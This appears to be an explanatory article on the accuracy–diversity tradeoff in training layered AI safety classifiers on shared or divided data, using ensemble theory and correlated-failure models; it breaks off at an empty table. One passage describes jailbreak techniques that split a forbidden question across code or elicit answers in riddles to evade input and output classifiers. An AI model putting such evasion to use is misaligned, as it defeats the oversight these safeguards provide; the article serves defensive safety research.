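# The accuracy–diversity tradeoff in training safety classifiers on separate data

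## Stacked safety classifiers and the ways they can share training data

A safety classifier, also called a filter or guard model, is a trained model that judges whether a prompt, or an AI system's output or action, is harmful. Companies that run large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often put several safeguards on the same traffic. Together these safeguards form a stack, and each one is a layer. Companies hope that one layer will catch what another misses.

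Whether one classifier in a stack catches what another misses depends partly on their training data. A developer with a fixed supply of labeled examples can train every classifier on all of them, but the classifiers may then share the same blind spots. If the developer instead divides the examples among the classifiers, they may fail on different inputs, but each has less to learn from and makes more mistakes. Researchers who study ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs are combined, call this a tradeoff between accuracy and diversity.

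### How a classifier learns what to block

Developers usually build a safety classifier from a base model, a network that has already learned language from a very large body of text. They fine-tune the model, which means they continue its training on a much smaller set of prompts or conversations, each with a correct label such as "safe" or "unsafe".

These training sets vary a good deal in size. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model for the gaming platform Roblox, fine-tuned from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 384,233 examples. The paper gives a figure of 86,759 examples for WildGuard, an earlier open guard model. Alibaba's Qwen team used more than 1.19 million, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). To label the unlabeled examples, the team had several of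 its own language models vote, and checked the results against a small set that humans had labeled.

A classifier of this kind typically produces a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the layer lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate, so a miss rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

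Developers can set the thresholds of a stack jointly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its models from giving out chemical-weapons information. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) without pushing the whole system's false-alarm rate above fixed limits.

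### Where the layers sit

One of those two classifiers reads the user's prompt. The other reads the model's answer word by word as it appears and can stop it partway. Attackers exploited the fact that each classifier saw only one side of the exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report prompts that scattered a forbidden question across harmless-looking computer code, and others that had the model answer in riddles or code words, so that the answer looked innocent without the question. Their replacement reads the prompt and answer together. They also added a probe, a very small classifier that works on the model's internal activations. The network computes these numbers anyway while it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation.

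AI agents, which can run commands and change files as well as write text, need a safety layer that checks their actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. It checks risky commands before they run, using only the user's messages and the commands themselves. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision.

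A current production stack mixes these types. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around the model, classifiers on activations, and classifiers that check an agent's reasoning and actions. Some stacks also contain layers with no trained part. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a seven-layer stack in which one layer was a fixed instruction that primes the model to refuse. Developers can choose how to divide training data only for layers that have some. Anthropic's action classifier, for instance, has no fine-tuning set to divide, because it is a general-purpose model that follows a written template.

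### What a second layer is worth

The simplest way to combine layers is the any-flag rule, under which the stack blocks an item if at least one layer flags it. A harmful item then passes only if every layer misses it, but one layer's mistake is enough to block a harmless item. Some systems instead require layers to agree before blocking. In Anthropic's coding agent, a fast first check sends the actions it flags to a slower second check, and the system blocks only those that both flag. Anthropic found that the second check cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on the company's own traffic, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 dangerous actions. The any-flag rule lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate, which suits a developer who is most concerned about misses.

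Under this rule, stacking reduces misses because the layers' miss rates multiply when their misses are independent. Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of harmful prompts, and 1,000 harmful prompts arrive. The first layer lets 100 through. If the second layer's misses are independent of the first's, it lets through 10 of those 100, and the joint miss rate, the share of harmful items that every layer lets through, is 1%. If the second layer misses exactly the same prompts as the first, it lets all 100 through, and the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as with the first layer alone.

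Adding layers widens the gap between the joint failure rates for independent and perfectly correlated failures. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and once in ten if their failures coincide perfectly. Real pairs can fall well between these extremes. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions and found that both missed the same 5.2%.

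The usual measure of this overlap is the error correlation, written ρ or φ. Each layer has a list with a 1 for every harmful item it missed and a 0 for every one it caught, and the error correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 only if the two layers miss exactly the same items. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful items, a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 5.5%, halfway between the 1% expected for independent misses and the 10% for identical ones.

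Adding a layer whose errors are nearly uncorrelated with the first layer's helps little if the new layer misses most dangerous commands. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows this, with human testers as one of the two layers. The company slipped one dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid software testers, who had to approve or reject it, and ran its action classifier on the same commands. The testers approved 910 of them, the classifier missed 116, and both missed 110. Independent errors would have produced about 100 joint misses, so the correlation was roughly 0.09, close to zero. Yet adding a tester behind the classifier would have caught only six more commands, because the testers approved most of the commands they saw.

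### Sharing and dividing the examples

Shared training data is one reason two layers can miss the same things. If the examples contain no harmful requests in a certain language, or wrongly link a harmless word to danger, every model trained on them can learn the same fault. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this as the standard case for ensembles, whose members' errors are correlated because their training samples overlap.

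Examples of stacked classifiers that share training data are easy to find. Sharma and colleagues trained both of their classifiers on one body of synthetic conversations, which a language model wrote from a single list of permitted and forbidden topics. Adding the second classifier still helped. On a sample of prompts from human attackers, about 14% of attacks succeeded against safety training alone, 2% after the input classifier was added, and 0.5% after the output classifier was added as well. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks. But the two classifiers read different text, which may be enough to make them fail on different attacks whatever data they share.

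Stacked classifiers can also share training data without anyone choosing it. Of the 384,233 examples used to train the Roblox model, 210,402 come from the public datasets Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails. *GLiGuard* (2026), a much smaller classifier with a different architecture, also trains on WildGuard's examples. A company that stacked WildGuard, the Roblox model and GLiGuard would have products from three makers, all trained on largely the same WildGuard conversations.

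OpenAI writes in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that it trains the model's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This does not by itself separate the training of one classifier from that of another.

Between complete sharing and complete separation there are several arrangements. The table shows them for two layers and a budget of 100,000 labeled examples.

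| Arrangement | Different examples per layer | Examples both layers train on | Sources and labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data | 100,000 | 100,000 | Same |
| Bootstrap samples | about 63,000 | about 40,000 | Same |
| Shared core of 20,000 plus private parts | 60,000 | 20,000 | Same, unless the private parts come from elsewhere |
| Random disjoint partition | 50,000 | 0 | Same |
| Separate sourcing | 50,000 | 0, if the sources do not overlap | Different |

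To make a bootstrap sample, the developer draws 100,000 times from the pool, putting the example back each time. Some examples are drawn several times, and about 37% are never drawn. Bagging means training each model on its own bootstrap sample and then combining the models' outputs. In a disjoint partition, the developer shuffles the pool and splits it so that no example trains two models. The Qwen team used a disjoint partition for another purpose when building its guard model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains that the team trained models on each half of the data and used them to correct the labels in the other half.

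The last two rows of the table look alike by example count, but they differ in what the layers inherit. A random partition changes only which examples each layer trains on. Both halves still come from the same places, and the same labelers label them under the same rules. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports, for example, that WildGuard's training labels come from the language model GPT-4. If GPT-4 occasionally mislabels a prompt by accident, that error falls into only one half, so the two layers don't learn the same errors. But if it regularly labels some kind of veiled request as harmless, each half contains some of those wrong labels, and both layers learn to let such requests through. Similarly, if the pool lacks a kind of attack, both halves lack it too.

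Separate sourcing, where the developer collects and labels each layer's data independently, can also change the labeling errors and the gaps. But *DT-Guard* (2026) notes that public safety datasets differ in their labels, in how finely they divide risks and in their annotation criteria. Two layers trained on such datasets may disagree because their labelers had different rules about what counts as harmful. Under the any-flag rule, the stack then tends to block whatever either set of rules forbids. Some of that disagreement is useful diversity, but some only adds false alarms.

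Datasets with different names can also share a source. *ExpGuard* (2026) compares its own dataset with existing ones by how similar the prompts are in meaning, and finds an overlap of 5.1% with WildGuard's data but 18.6% with BeaverTails. The overlap with BeaverTails is higher because ExpGuard's data and BeaverTails both draw on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that Anthropic released.

In any of these arrangements, dividing the training data helps only if the layers jointly miss fewer harmful items at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose two layers trained on the whole pool each miss 10% of harmful items and jointly miss 5%, so the second catches half of what the first misses. Trained on half the pool each, they might each miss 13%. To bring the joint miss rate below 5%, the second layer would then have to catch more than 61% of what the first misses. Training on less data will almost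 certainly reduce each layer's accuracy by some amount, since Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers caught more jailbreaks the more data they trained on. Dividing the data may also make the layers' errors more diverse, but this is less certain. The false-alarm rate has to be held fixed because lowering a weaker layer's threshold can offset its extra misses by flagging more harmless items, and because layers that disagree more may also raise false alarms on different harmless items.

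The evidence on whether dividing training data among classifiers helps comes from the mathematics of ensembles, experiments that train the same kind of model on whole, resampled and divided data, the accuracy of harmful-content classifiers at different training-set sizes, counts of how often classifiers in a stack miss the same content, and calculations of what a labeling budget buys. Much of the theory covers systems that average their models' predictions, not systems that block content when any one layer flags it.

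## What theory says about averaging models that disagree

The oldest exact results on disagreement among models concern ensembles that average. Each model scores an input, and the ensemble outputs the mean score. Averaging is the place to start even for any-flag stacks, because accuracy and diversity have precise definitions for averaged ensembles, and theorists have worked out what happens when two models each train on half of the data.

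### Ambiguity

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that the squared error of an averaged ensemble splits exactly into two parts. Write y for the right answer (1 for a harmful item, 0 for a harmless one), sᵢ for the score from model i, and s̄ for the mean score. Each model's error is the ensemble's error minus that model's distance from the mean:

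y − sᵢ = (y − s̄) − (sᵢ − s̄)

Squaring both sides gives

(y − sᵢ)² = (y − s̄)² − 2(y − s̄)(sᵢ − s̄) + (sᵢ − s̄)²

Now average this over the models. The middle term disappears, because distances from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(y − s̄)² = average of (y − sᵢ)² − average of (sᵢ − s̄)²

The left side is the ensemble's squared error. The first term on the right is the average error of its members. The last term is the ambiguity, which measures how far the members spread around their own mean.

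Suppose two classifiers give a harmful item, labeled 1, scores of 0.2 and 0.6. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. Each score lies 0.2 from the mean of 0.4, so the ambiguity (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.04. The ensemble's squared error is 0.36, which is the average error minus the ambiguity (0.40 − 0.04).

Ambiguity is never negative, so an averaged ensemble's error is never higher than the average error of its members. It can be higher than the error of the best member, which here is the second classifier, with an error of 0.16. More ambiguity also doesn't always make an ensemble better. Two classifiers that both score the item 0.4 have no ambiguity, and their ensemble has the same error as the first pair's, 0.36. The first pair's ambiguity only offsets the higher average error of its members.

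At a blocking threshold of 0.5, averaging misses the harmful item in both cases because the average score is 0.4. The any-flag rule catches the item when the scores are 0.2 and 0.6, because 0.6 is above the threshold, but misses it when both are 0.4.

A developer could measure ambiguity on ordinary unlabeled traffic, because the ambiguity term does not include the right answer y. Only the average error requires labels. But Krogh and Vedelsby warn that low ambiguity does not imply low error, since models that share a strong bias agree even when they are wrong.

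Krogh and Vedelsby also tried to raise ambiguity by withholding data, conjecturing that the gain in ambiguity would outweigh the loss in accuracy. They trained five small neural networks to learn a simple square-wave function from 200 examples, withholding a different 40 from each network, so any two networks shared 120 examples. Over 12 runs, the ensemble's error was the same as with no data withheld. In other set-ups the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and they concluded that it was still unclear when the method helps.

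### Two half-data models against one full-data model

Whether withholding data helps depends on what kind of error the models make. Bias and variance are defined over many models, each trained on its own training set of the same size drawn from the same source. For a given input, bias is the gap between the models' average score and the right answer, and variance is how much their scores scatter around that average. For a pair of models, covariance measures how much their scores rise and fall together as the training data change.

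In 1996 Ueda and Nakano combined these quantities into a formula for the expected squared error of an average of M models:

expected error = bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance + noise

Variance here is averaged over the members, and covariance over pairs of members. Noise is the error that no model could avoid because the labels are inconsistent. Averaging more models shrinks the variance term towards zero but not the covariance term, so a thousand models whose predictions all vary together are hardly better than one.

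Splitting the data at random into two disjoint halves removes the covariance. If the examples are independent draws from one source, the two halves are also independent, so an accident of sampling in one half has no effect on the model trained on the other. Meir makes this point for linear regression in *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators*, where removing the covariance is the only benefit of splitting the data.

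But each model now has half as many examples. In many well-behaved cases variance is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so halving the data doubles the variance. Averaging two independent models then halves the variance, which brings it back to that of a single model trained on all the data. The same is true of ten models each trained on a tenth of the data.

Averaging does not offset any increase in bias from splitting the data. In Meir's model, bias either rises or stays the same when the training set shrinks. If variance falls as 1/n, where n is the training set size, two averaged half-data models have the same variance as one full-data model but may have higher bias.

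Random choices made during training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, are a second source of variance in neural networks. Averaging two networks reduces this variance by the same amount whether they are trained on separate halves of the pool or both on the whole pool with different random seeds, so the reduction is not a benefit of splitting. The table shows the result for a case in which the data contribute a variance of 0.02 with the full pool and 0.04 with half of it, and the seed contributes 0.01 either way.

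| Arrangement | Variance of each model | Covariance | Variance of the average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full-data model | 0.03 | none | 0.03 | that of the full pool |
| Two full-data models, different seeds | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.025 | that of the full pool |
| Two half-data models | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | that of half the pool, the same or larger |

The last two rows are the relevant comparison for a developer who will run two classifiers anyway. On these assumptions, the half-data pair has no advantage in variance.

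The tie is also slightly generous to splitting, because 1/n is only an approximation. Ramchandran and Mukherjee, in *On Ensembling vs Merging*, compared one least-squares regression on a whole dataset with the best weighted average of two regressions, each fitted to one part. They found that the variance of the single regression, divided by that of the average, approaches

(1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ)

where γ is the number of input variables divided by the number of examples. With a hundred examples per variable, the split version has about 1% more variance. With ten it has 12.5% more, and with four it has 50% more. Neither version has any bias in this setting, so the single regression wins or, when examples are very plentiful, ties.

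### When dividing the data can win

Splitting the data can work better than training on the full pool when the learner is unstable, meaning small changes in its training data cause large changes in its predictions. Its variance when trained on the full pool may then be much higher than the 1/n rule suggests.

Meir's formulas show that splitting the data between two models can help or hurt, depending on the number of examples. Least-squares regression is most erratic when the number of examples is close to the number of input variables, because it then fits the noise in nearly every example. Suppose there are 1,000 input variables and the true relationship is linear, with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. With 1,200 examples, a single regression on all of them has an expected error of 1.25, not counting the noise. Always predicting the average would do better, with an error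 of 1. Averaging two regressions trained on 600 examples each gives an expected error of about 0.47. With 4,000 examples, the single regression does better than the split pair, with an error of 0.083 compared with 0.125.

The gain from splitting is less impressive than it looks, because simply discarding data also helps. In the first case, a developer could discard 600 of the 1,200 examples, fit one regression to the rest and reduce the error from 1.25 to about 0.78. When discarding half the data helps that much, the training method is at fault. Taniguchi and Tresp list weight decay (a penalty on large weights), early stopping and pruning as other ways to stabilize it. All three lower a model's variance and raise its bias, so averaging has less variance to remove.

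Large training sets also favor sharing. On his research page *Bias and variance*, the computer scientist Geoff Webb reports that variance tends to shrink relative to bias as the sample grows. The guard models described earlier had large training sets, but it is hard to say where a fine-tuned language model falls on Meir's curves. It has far more parameters than training examples, and it starts from a network already trained on language. If most of its remaining error is bias, a random split would help little.

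Ramchandran and Mukherjee found one way of dividing data that helps models whose error is mostly bias. They analyzed random forests, which average many decision trees, and showed that when data fall into natural clusters, training one forest per cluster and combining them beats training one forest on everything. In earlier simulations they cite, this reduced prediction error by more than 60% in some cases. However, each forest there learned from a different kind of input, which would not happen if the pool were shuffled and cut in two.

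### Why shared bias survives a random split

Labelers regularly mark certain veiled harmful requests as harmless. If they make this mistake 70% of the time, a model that learns their labels faithfully will give such requests a score of about 0.3, whether it trains on the whole pool or on a random half. Two half-data models might score one request 0.25 and 0.35. Their average is still 0.3 and its squared error is still 0.49, because the ambiguity is only 0.0025.

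Further random splitting does not help, because models trained on any part of the pool would learn the same score. The covariance is zero throughout. Covariance describes how two models' scores at one input vary together over repeated draws of training data, whereas the error correlation ρ compares two layers' misses across many inputs. Two models trained on independent samples can have a high error correlation because the same inputs are hard for both.

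*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this. If all the members belong to one model family and differ only by random draws, the ensemble's bias equals the average bias of its members, and diversity cannot exceed their average variance. Disagreement between such models can therefore cancel only variance. In one experiment on California house prices, an average of 30 decision trees had a squared error of 0.30, of which about 0.28 was bias, so adding more trees could remove at most about 0.02.

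Averaging reduces bias only if the members differ in what they would predict on average over all training draws. Wood and colleagues call this difference disparity and discuss it for ensembles that mix types of model. The algebra is the same if the difference comes from separately sourced data. Suppose a second set of labelers recognizes 90% of the veiled requests as harmful, so that models trained on their labels average 0.9. Averaging this with the first source's 0.3 gives 0.6, with a squared bias of 0.16, while the two sources' squared biases average 0.25. The disparity accounts for the difference of 0.09. Using only the second source would lower the squared bias further, to 0.01, but a developer may not know in advance which labelers are right about which requests.

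### Beyond squared error

Developers usually train classifiers to minimize cross-entropy instead of squared error. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so it punishes confident mistakes heavily. Wood and colleagues proved that for cross-entropy and a broad family of other losses,

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

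Diversity here is the expected disagreement between the ensemble's members and its output, measured with the same loss. For squared error, it equals the expected ambiguity.

The theorem requires the ensemble to combine its members' predictions using a rule that depends on the loss. For squared error, the rule is the ordinary mean. For cross-entropy, it is a normalized geometric mean, which for a yes-or-no question means converting each probability to log-odds, averaging those and converting back to a probability.

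With the earlier scores of 0.2 and 0.6, the matching rule gives 0.38, while averaging the probabilities directly gives 0.4. If the item is harmful, the members' cross-entropies average 1.060 and the matching rule's is 0.968, a gain of 0.092. The gain is the same if the item is harmless, so one can calculate the benefit of disagreement without knowing the label. Direct averaging also gives a gain in both cases, but it is 0.144 if the item is harmful and 0.059 if it is harmless, so calculating it requires the label.

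Results for other losses have similar limits. Wood, Mu and Brown (2022), in *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*, show that simple averaging of raw scores works for the logistic loss but not for the exponential loss behind AdaBoost. Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity*, cover any smooth loss, but their approximation gets worse on inputs where several members are far from the right answer, which are often the inputs a safety developer cares about most.

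Although diversity enters the loss with a minus sign, Wood and colleagues argue that more of it reduces the loss only if bias and variance don't change. They trained ensembles of small and larger networks to recognize handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the ensembles of larger networks did better because each network was much more accurate. Dividing training data among models carries a similar risk that they will disagree more but each be less accurate.

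### Yes-or-no decisions

A filter eventually has to block an item or let it through, so the natural loss is 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Wood and colleagues proved that under this loss, the effect of diversity depends on the labels, whatever rule is used to combine the models.

Suppose one of two layers flags an item and the other does not. Exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error is 0.5. If the system blocks disputed items, its error is 0 when the item is harmful and 1 when it is harmless. That is 0.5 below the layers' average in the first case and 0.5 above it in the second. Letting disputed items through reverses these results.

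For majority votes, Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, separated the two effects:

majority error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity

Good diversity is the share of votes that are wrong but outvoted. Bad diversity is the share that are right but outvoted.

Suppose three classifiers vote on ten harmful items and each misses three. If the nine misses fall on nine different items, every miss is outvoted. Good diversity is then 9 votes out of 30, or 0.3, which cancels the average error of 0.3 and leaves the majority with no errors. Now suppose each classifier still misses three items, but the misses overlap, so that two classifiers miss each of four items and one misses a fifth. The majority gets those four items wrong. Good diversity falls to 1/30, and the four correct votes that lost make bad diversity 4/30. The majority's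 error is therefore 0.3 − 0.033 + 0.133 = 0.4, which is higher than the error of any single classifier.

A stack using the any-flag rule would catch all ten items in both cases, because at least one of the three classifiers flags each item. Whether a pattern of disagreement is good or bad therefore depends on the rule that combines the decisions.

This helps explain why researchers have struggled to find a single measure of diversity that predicts how well an ensemble will do. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten candidates and ended up doubting that such measures were much use for building ensembles. *A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* (2020) disputes that conclusion based on extensive further experiments. Bian and Chen (2019), in *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?*, found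 that extra diversity reduced error effectively only within certain ranges.

The experiments may have produced different results partly because they varied different things. When Wood and colleagues added members of a fixed kind to an ensemble, diversity explained more than 99% of the variation in how much the ensemble improved on its average member. When they kept ten decision trees and changed the trees' depth, the figure fell to about 59%. Dividing a training set resembles changing the depth, because both also change how accurate each model is. So a developer who measures more disagreement after a split can't conclude from this that the stack has improved.

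### Stacks that do not average

The averaging results do not apply to a stack that blocks an item whenever any layer flags it. Krogh and Vedelsby's guarantee is that an ensemble is at least as good as its average member. A stronger guarantee holds for the stack's misses, since it misses no more harmful items than the layer that misses the fewest. But Krogh and Vedelsby's guarantee does not hold for its false alarms, because the stack blocks at least as many harmless items as the layer that blocks the most.

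Ambiguity can also change without affecting any decision. Scores of 0.1 and 0.3 have more ambiguity than two scores of 0.2, but with a threshold of 0.5 both pairs let the item through.

The variance argument for half-data models needs the most care because it assumes that averaging will cancel the extra scatter in their scores. In a stack, each layer instead compares its own noisy score with its own threshold. Suppose full-data and half-data models both give a harmful prompt an average score of 0.4 over training draws, and their scores follow a bell curve with the variances from the table above. With a threshold of 0.5, one full-data model catches the prompt about 28% of the time, and the average of two half-data models catches it about 26% of the time. Two half-data models under the any-flag rule catch it about 55% of the time, because either score may land above the threshold by chance.

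The extra scatter has the same effect on a harmless prompt with an average score of 0.4, which the stack would also block about 55% of the time. The developer has to raise the thresholds to bring the false-alarm rate back down, which loses some of the extra catches. How many remain depends on how the scores of harmful and harmless prompts are distributed around the threshold, and can't be determined from the squared error of an averaged score alone.

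## What theory says about filters that block when any one objects

The theory of any-flag stacks uses the layers' decisions instead of their scores. For two layers, the rate at which both miss depends only on each layer's miss rate and the correlation between their misses.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

For each harmful item, let m₁ be 1 for a miss by the first layer and 0 for a catch, and let m₂ be the same for the second. Their averages over all harmful items are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product m₁m₂ is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here means

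covariance = joint miss rate − p₁p₂

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what the joint miss rate would be if misses were independent, and the second is the excess due to correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed apply this identity to stacks of language-model safeguards. They point out that even when misses are positively correlated, a second layer still helps if it catches anything the first one misses.

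The second layer can catch a much smaller share of the harmful items the first layer misses than of harmful items overall. In the earlier example, where each layer misses 10% of harmful items and ρ is 0.5, the second layer catches 90% of all harmful items but only 45% of those the first layer misses.

Improving one layer may therefore fail to improve the stack. Yang added a pack of cloud-security rules to a rule-based filter for agent actions, and the filter's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when the filter was stacked with three language-model judges, the new rules caught nothing that the stack had previously let through.

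When the miss rates differ, ρ can't reach 1. Two layers can't jointly miss more items than the better one misses alone, so if p₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible correlation is

ρ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

Suppose one layer misses 5% of harmful items and the other misses 20%. The correlation between their misses can then be at most about 0.46, and at that value the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses. A developer who took 0.46 to mean moderate overlap would keep a layer that adds nothing. Yang therefore reports each correlation both unadjusted and as a fraction of its maximum.

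The correlation ρ between two layers' misses also has a minimum, which is close to zero when the layers are accurate. If each layer misses 10%, ρ can't go below about −0.11, the value at which they have no misses in common.

### The break-even correlation

The break-even correlation is the value at which the lower correlation from dividing the data exactly offsets the higher miss rates. Let p be the miss rate of each layer trained on the whole pool, ρ the correlation between those layers, and q the miss rate of each layer trained on half. Setting the two joint miss rates equal and solving for the half-data correlation gives

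break-even correlation = (p² + ρp(1 − p) − q²) / (q(1 − q))

Suppose two layers trained on the full data each miss 8% of harmful items, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Their joint miss rate is 0.0064 + 0.5 × 0.0736, or about 4.3%. If training each layer on half the data raises its miss rate to 10%, the joint miss rate becomes 0.01 + 0.09 × the new correlation. This is below 4.3% only if the new correlation is below about 0.37.

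The table shows the break-even correlation for other cases, with full-data layers that miss 8% throughout.

| Miss rate of each half-data layer | Full-data correlation 0.3 | Full-data correlation 0.5 | Full-data correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 12% | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 16% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Dividing the data is most likely to help when layers trained on all of it are highly correlated and training on half of it would reduce their accuracy only slightly. If the correlation between the full-data layers is only 0.3 and halving the data doubles each layer's miss rate to 16%, dividing the data helps only if the half-data layers are almost independent.

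### False alarms add up

These calculations cover only harmful items. For harmless items, if the layers' false-alarm rates are f₁ and f₂, then

stack's false-alarm rate = f₁ + f₂ − share of harmless items that both flag

If two layers block fractions f₁ and f₂ of harmless items, a filter that blocks whenever either layer objects will block at most f₁ + f₂ of them, as the medical-statistics paper *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes for pairs of diagnostic tests. For example, if each layer blocks 1% of harmless items, the combined filter blocks 1% if both flag the same items and almost 2% if their false alarms are independent.

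Doctors use the same rule when they treat a patient as ill if any test is positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain that this combination catches more disease when the tests' results are negatively correlated among ill patients, and raises fewer false alarms when they are positively correlated among healthy ones. A developer using the any-flag rule would likewise want layers that miss different harmful items but flag the same harmless ones. The developer has to measure the correlation among harmless items separately from ρ. Splitting the training data at random might lower both correlations, which would reduce misses but increase false alarms.

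To compare two stacks fairly, a developer has to hold the total false-alarm rate fixed. Suppose the limit is 1% and the full-data layers' false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, so each layer can flag 0.67% of harmless items. Suppose also that at this setting the full-data layers miss 8% of harmful items and the half-data layers miss 10%, as before. If the half-data layers' false alarms overlap less, that pair exceeds the 1% limit, and the developer has to raise both of its thresholds, which causes more misses.

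The next table shows how much this matters if the scores of harmful and harmless items follow bell curves of equal width.

| Correlation of the half-data layers' false alarms | False-alarm rate allowed per layer | Miss rate per layer | Break-even correlation for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67% | 10.0% | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.59% | 10.8% | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50% | 11.9% | 0.28 |

If dividing the data lowered the correlation to 0.3 for both misses and false alarms, the joint miss rate would fall from 4.3% to about 4.1% with the false-alarm limit enforced. Without enforcing that limit, the rate would appear to fall to 3.7%.

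The same limit applies when a developer is deciding whether to add a second layer. On these assumptions, a single full-data layer that used the whole 1% allowance would miss about 6.0% of harmful items, so adding the second layer lowers the miss rate from 6.0% to 4.3%, not from 8%.

### Why independent training does not give independent misses

A pair of filters trained on separate data has to get its correlation below the break-even level. How low the correlation can go depends on how much harmful items differ in difficulty. The theory comes from software engineering, where designers of safety-critical systems sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions will not fail together.

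Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions written in complete isolation still tend to fail together. Applied to classifiers, their argument starts from θ(x), the chance that a freshly trained layer misses item x. The chance is over everything random in building the layer, including which examples it trains on. Two layers built the same way on independent samples both miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful items gives

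joint miss rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average miss rate, and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies from item to item. The variance is never negative and is zero only if all items are equally hard. A miss by one layer suggests that the item is hard, so the other layer is more likely to miss it too.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five possible inputs, where a program's probability of failing ranges from 0 to 0.7 depending on the input. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two independently written programs both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

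Experiments support the theory. Littlewood and colleagues describe the best-known one, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million cases and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern for programs written by AI agents, with 429 joint failures compared with about 115 expected under independence.

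Suppose 90% of harmful prompts are plain and 10% are veiled, and a safety classifier trained on half the data misses 5% of the plain prompts and 55% of the veiled ones. Each classifier then misses 10% of harmful prompts overall. If two classifiers are trained on separate halves, 3.25% of harmful prompts get past both, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25 between their misses. No random split into halves can lower this correlation, because the veiled prompts are hard for both classifiers.

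### What a random split removes

Two layers trained on the same data share an additional cause of joint misses, which is the particular sample they both learned from. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the model to include influences shared by two development projects, such as a common set of tests. If the shared influence is a training sample, the joint miss rate has three parts:

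joint miss rate = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) + shared-sample term

The shared-sample term measures how much a layer's chance of missing an item varies from one training sample to another, averaged over items. If the shared sample contains few examples of some trick, both layers become more likely to miss it.

Salako and Strigini proved that when two versions are built the same way, replacing an influence they share with two independent ones never raises their expected joint failure rate, provided each version's own chances of failure stay the same. A developer can meet this condition by collecting a second pool as large as the first from the same source, but not by cutting one pool in half, since that leaves each layer with less training data and usually increases the other two terms.

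Dividing the data therefore helps when the shared-sample term is larger than the growth in the other two terms. In both cases in the table, the full-data layers each miss 8%, with a correlation of 0.5, and the half-data layers each miss 10%. The half-data column of the first case is the example above. Difficulty varies more in the second case, where half-data layers miss 3% of plain prompts and 73% of veiled ones.

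| Part of the joint miss rate | Moderate variation, full data | Moderate variation, half data | Wide variation, full data | Wide variation, half data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
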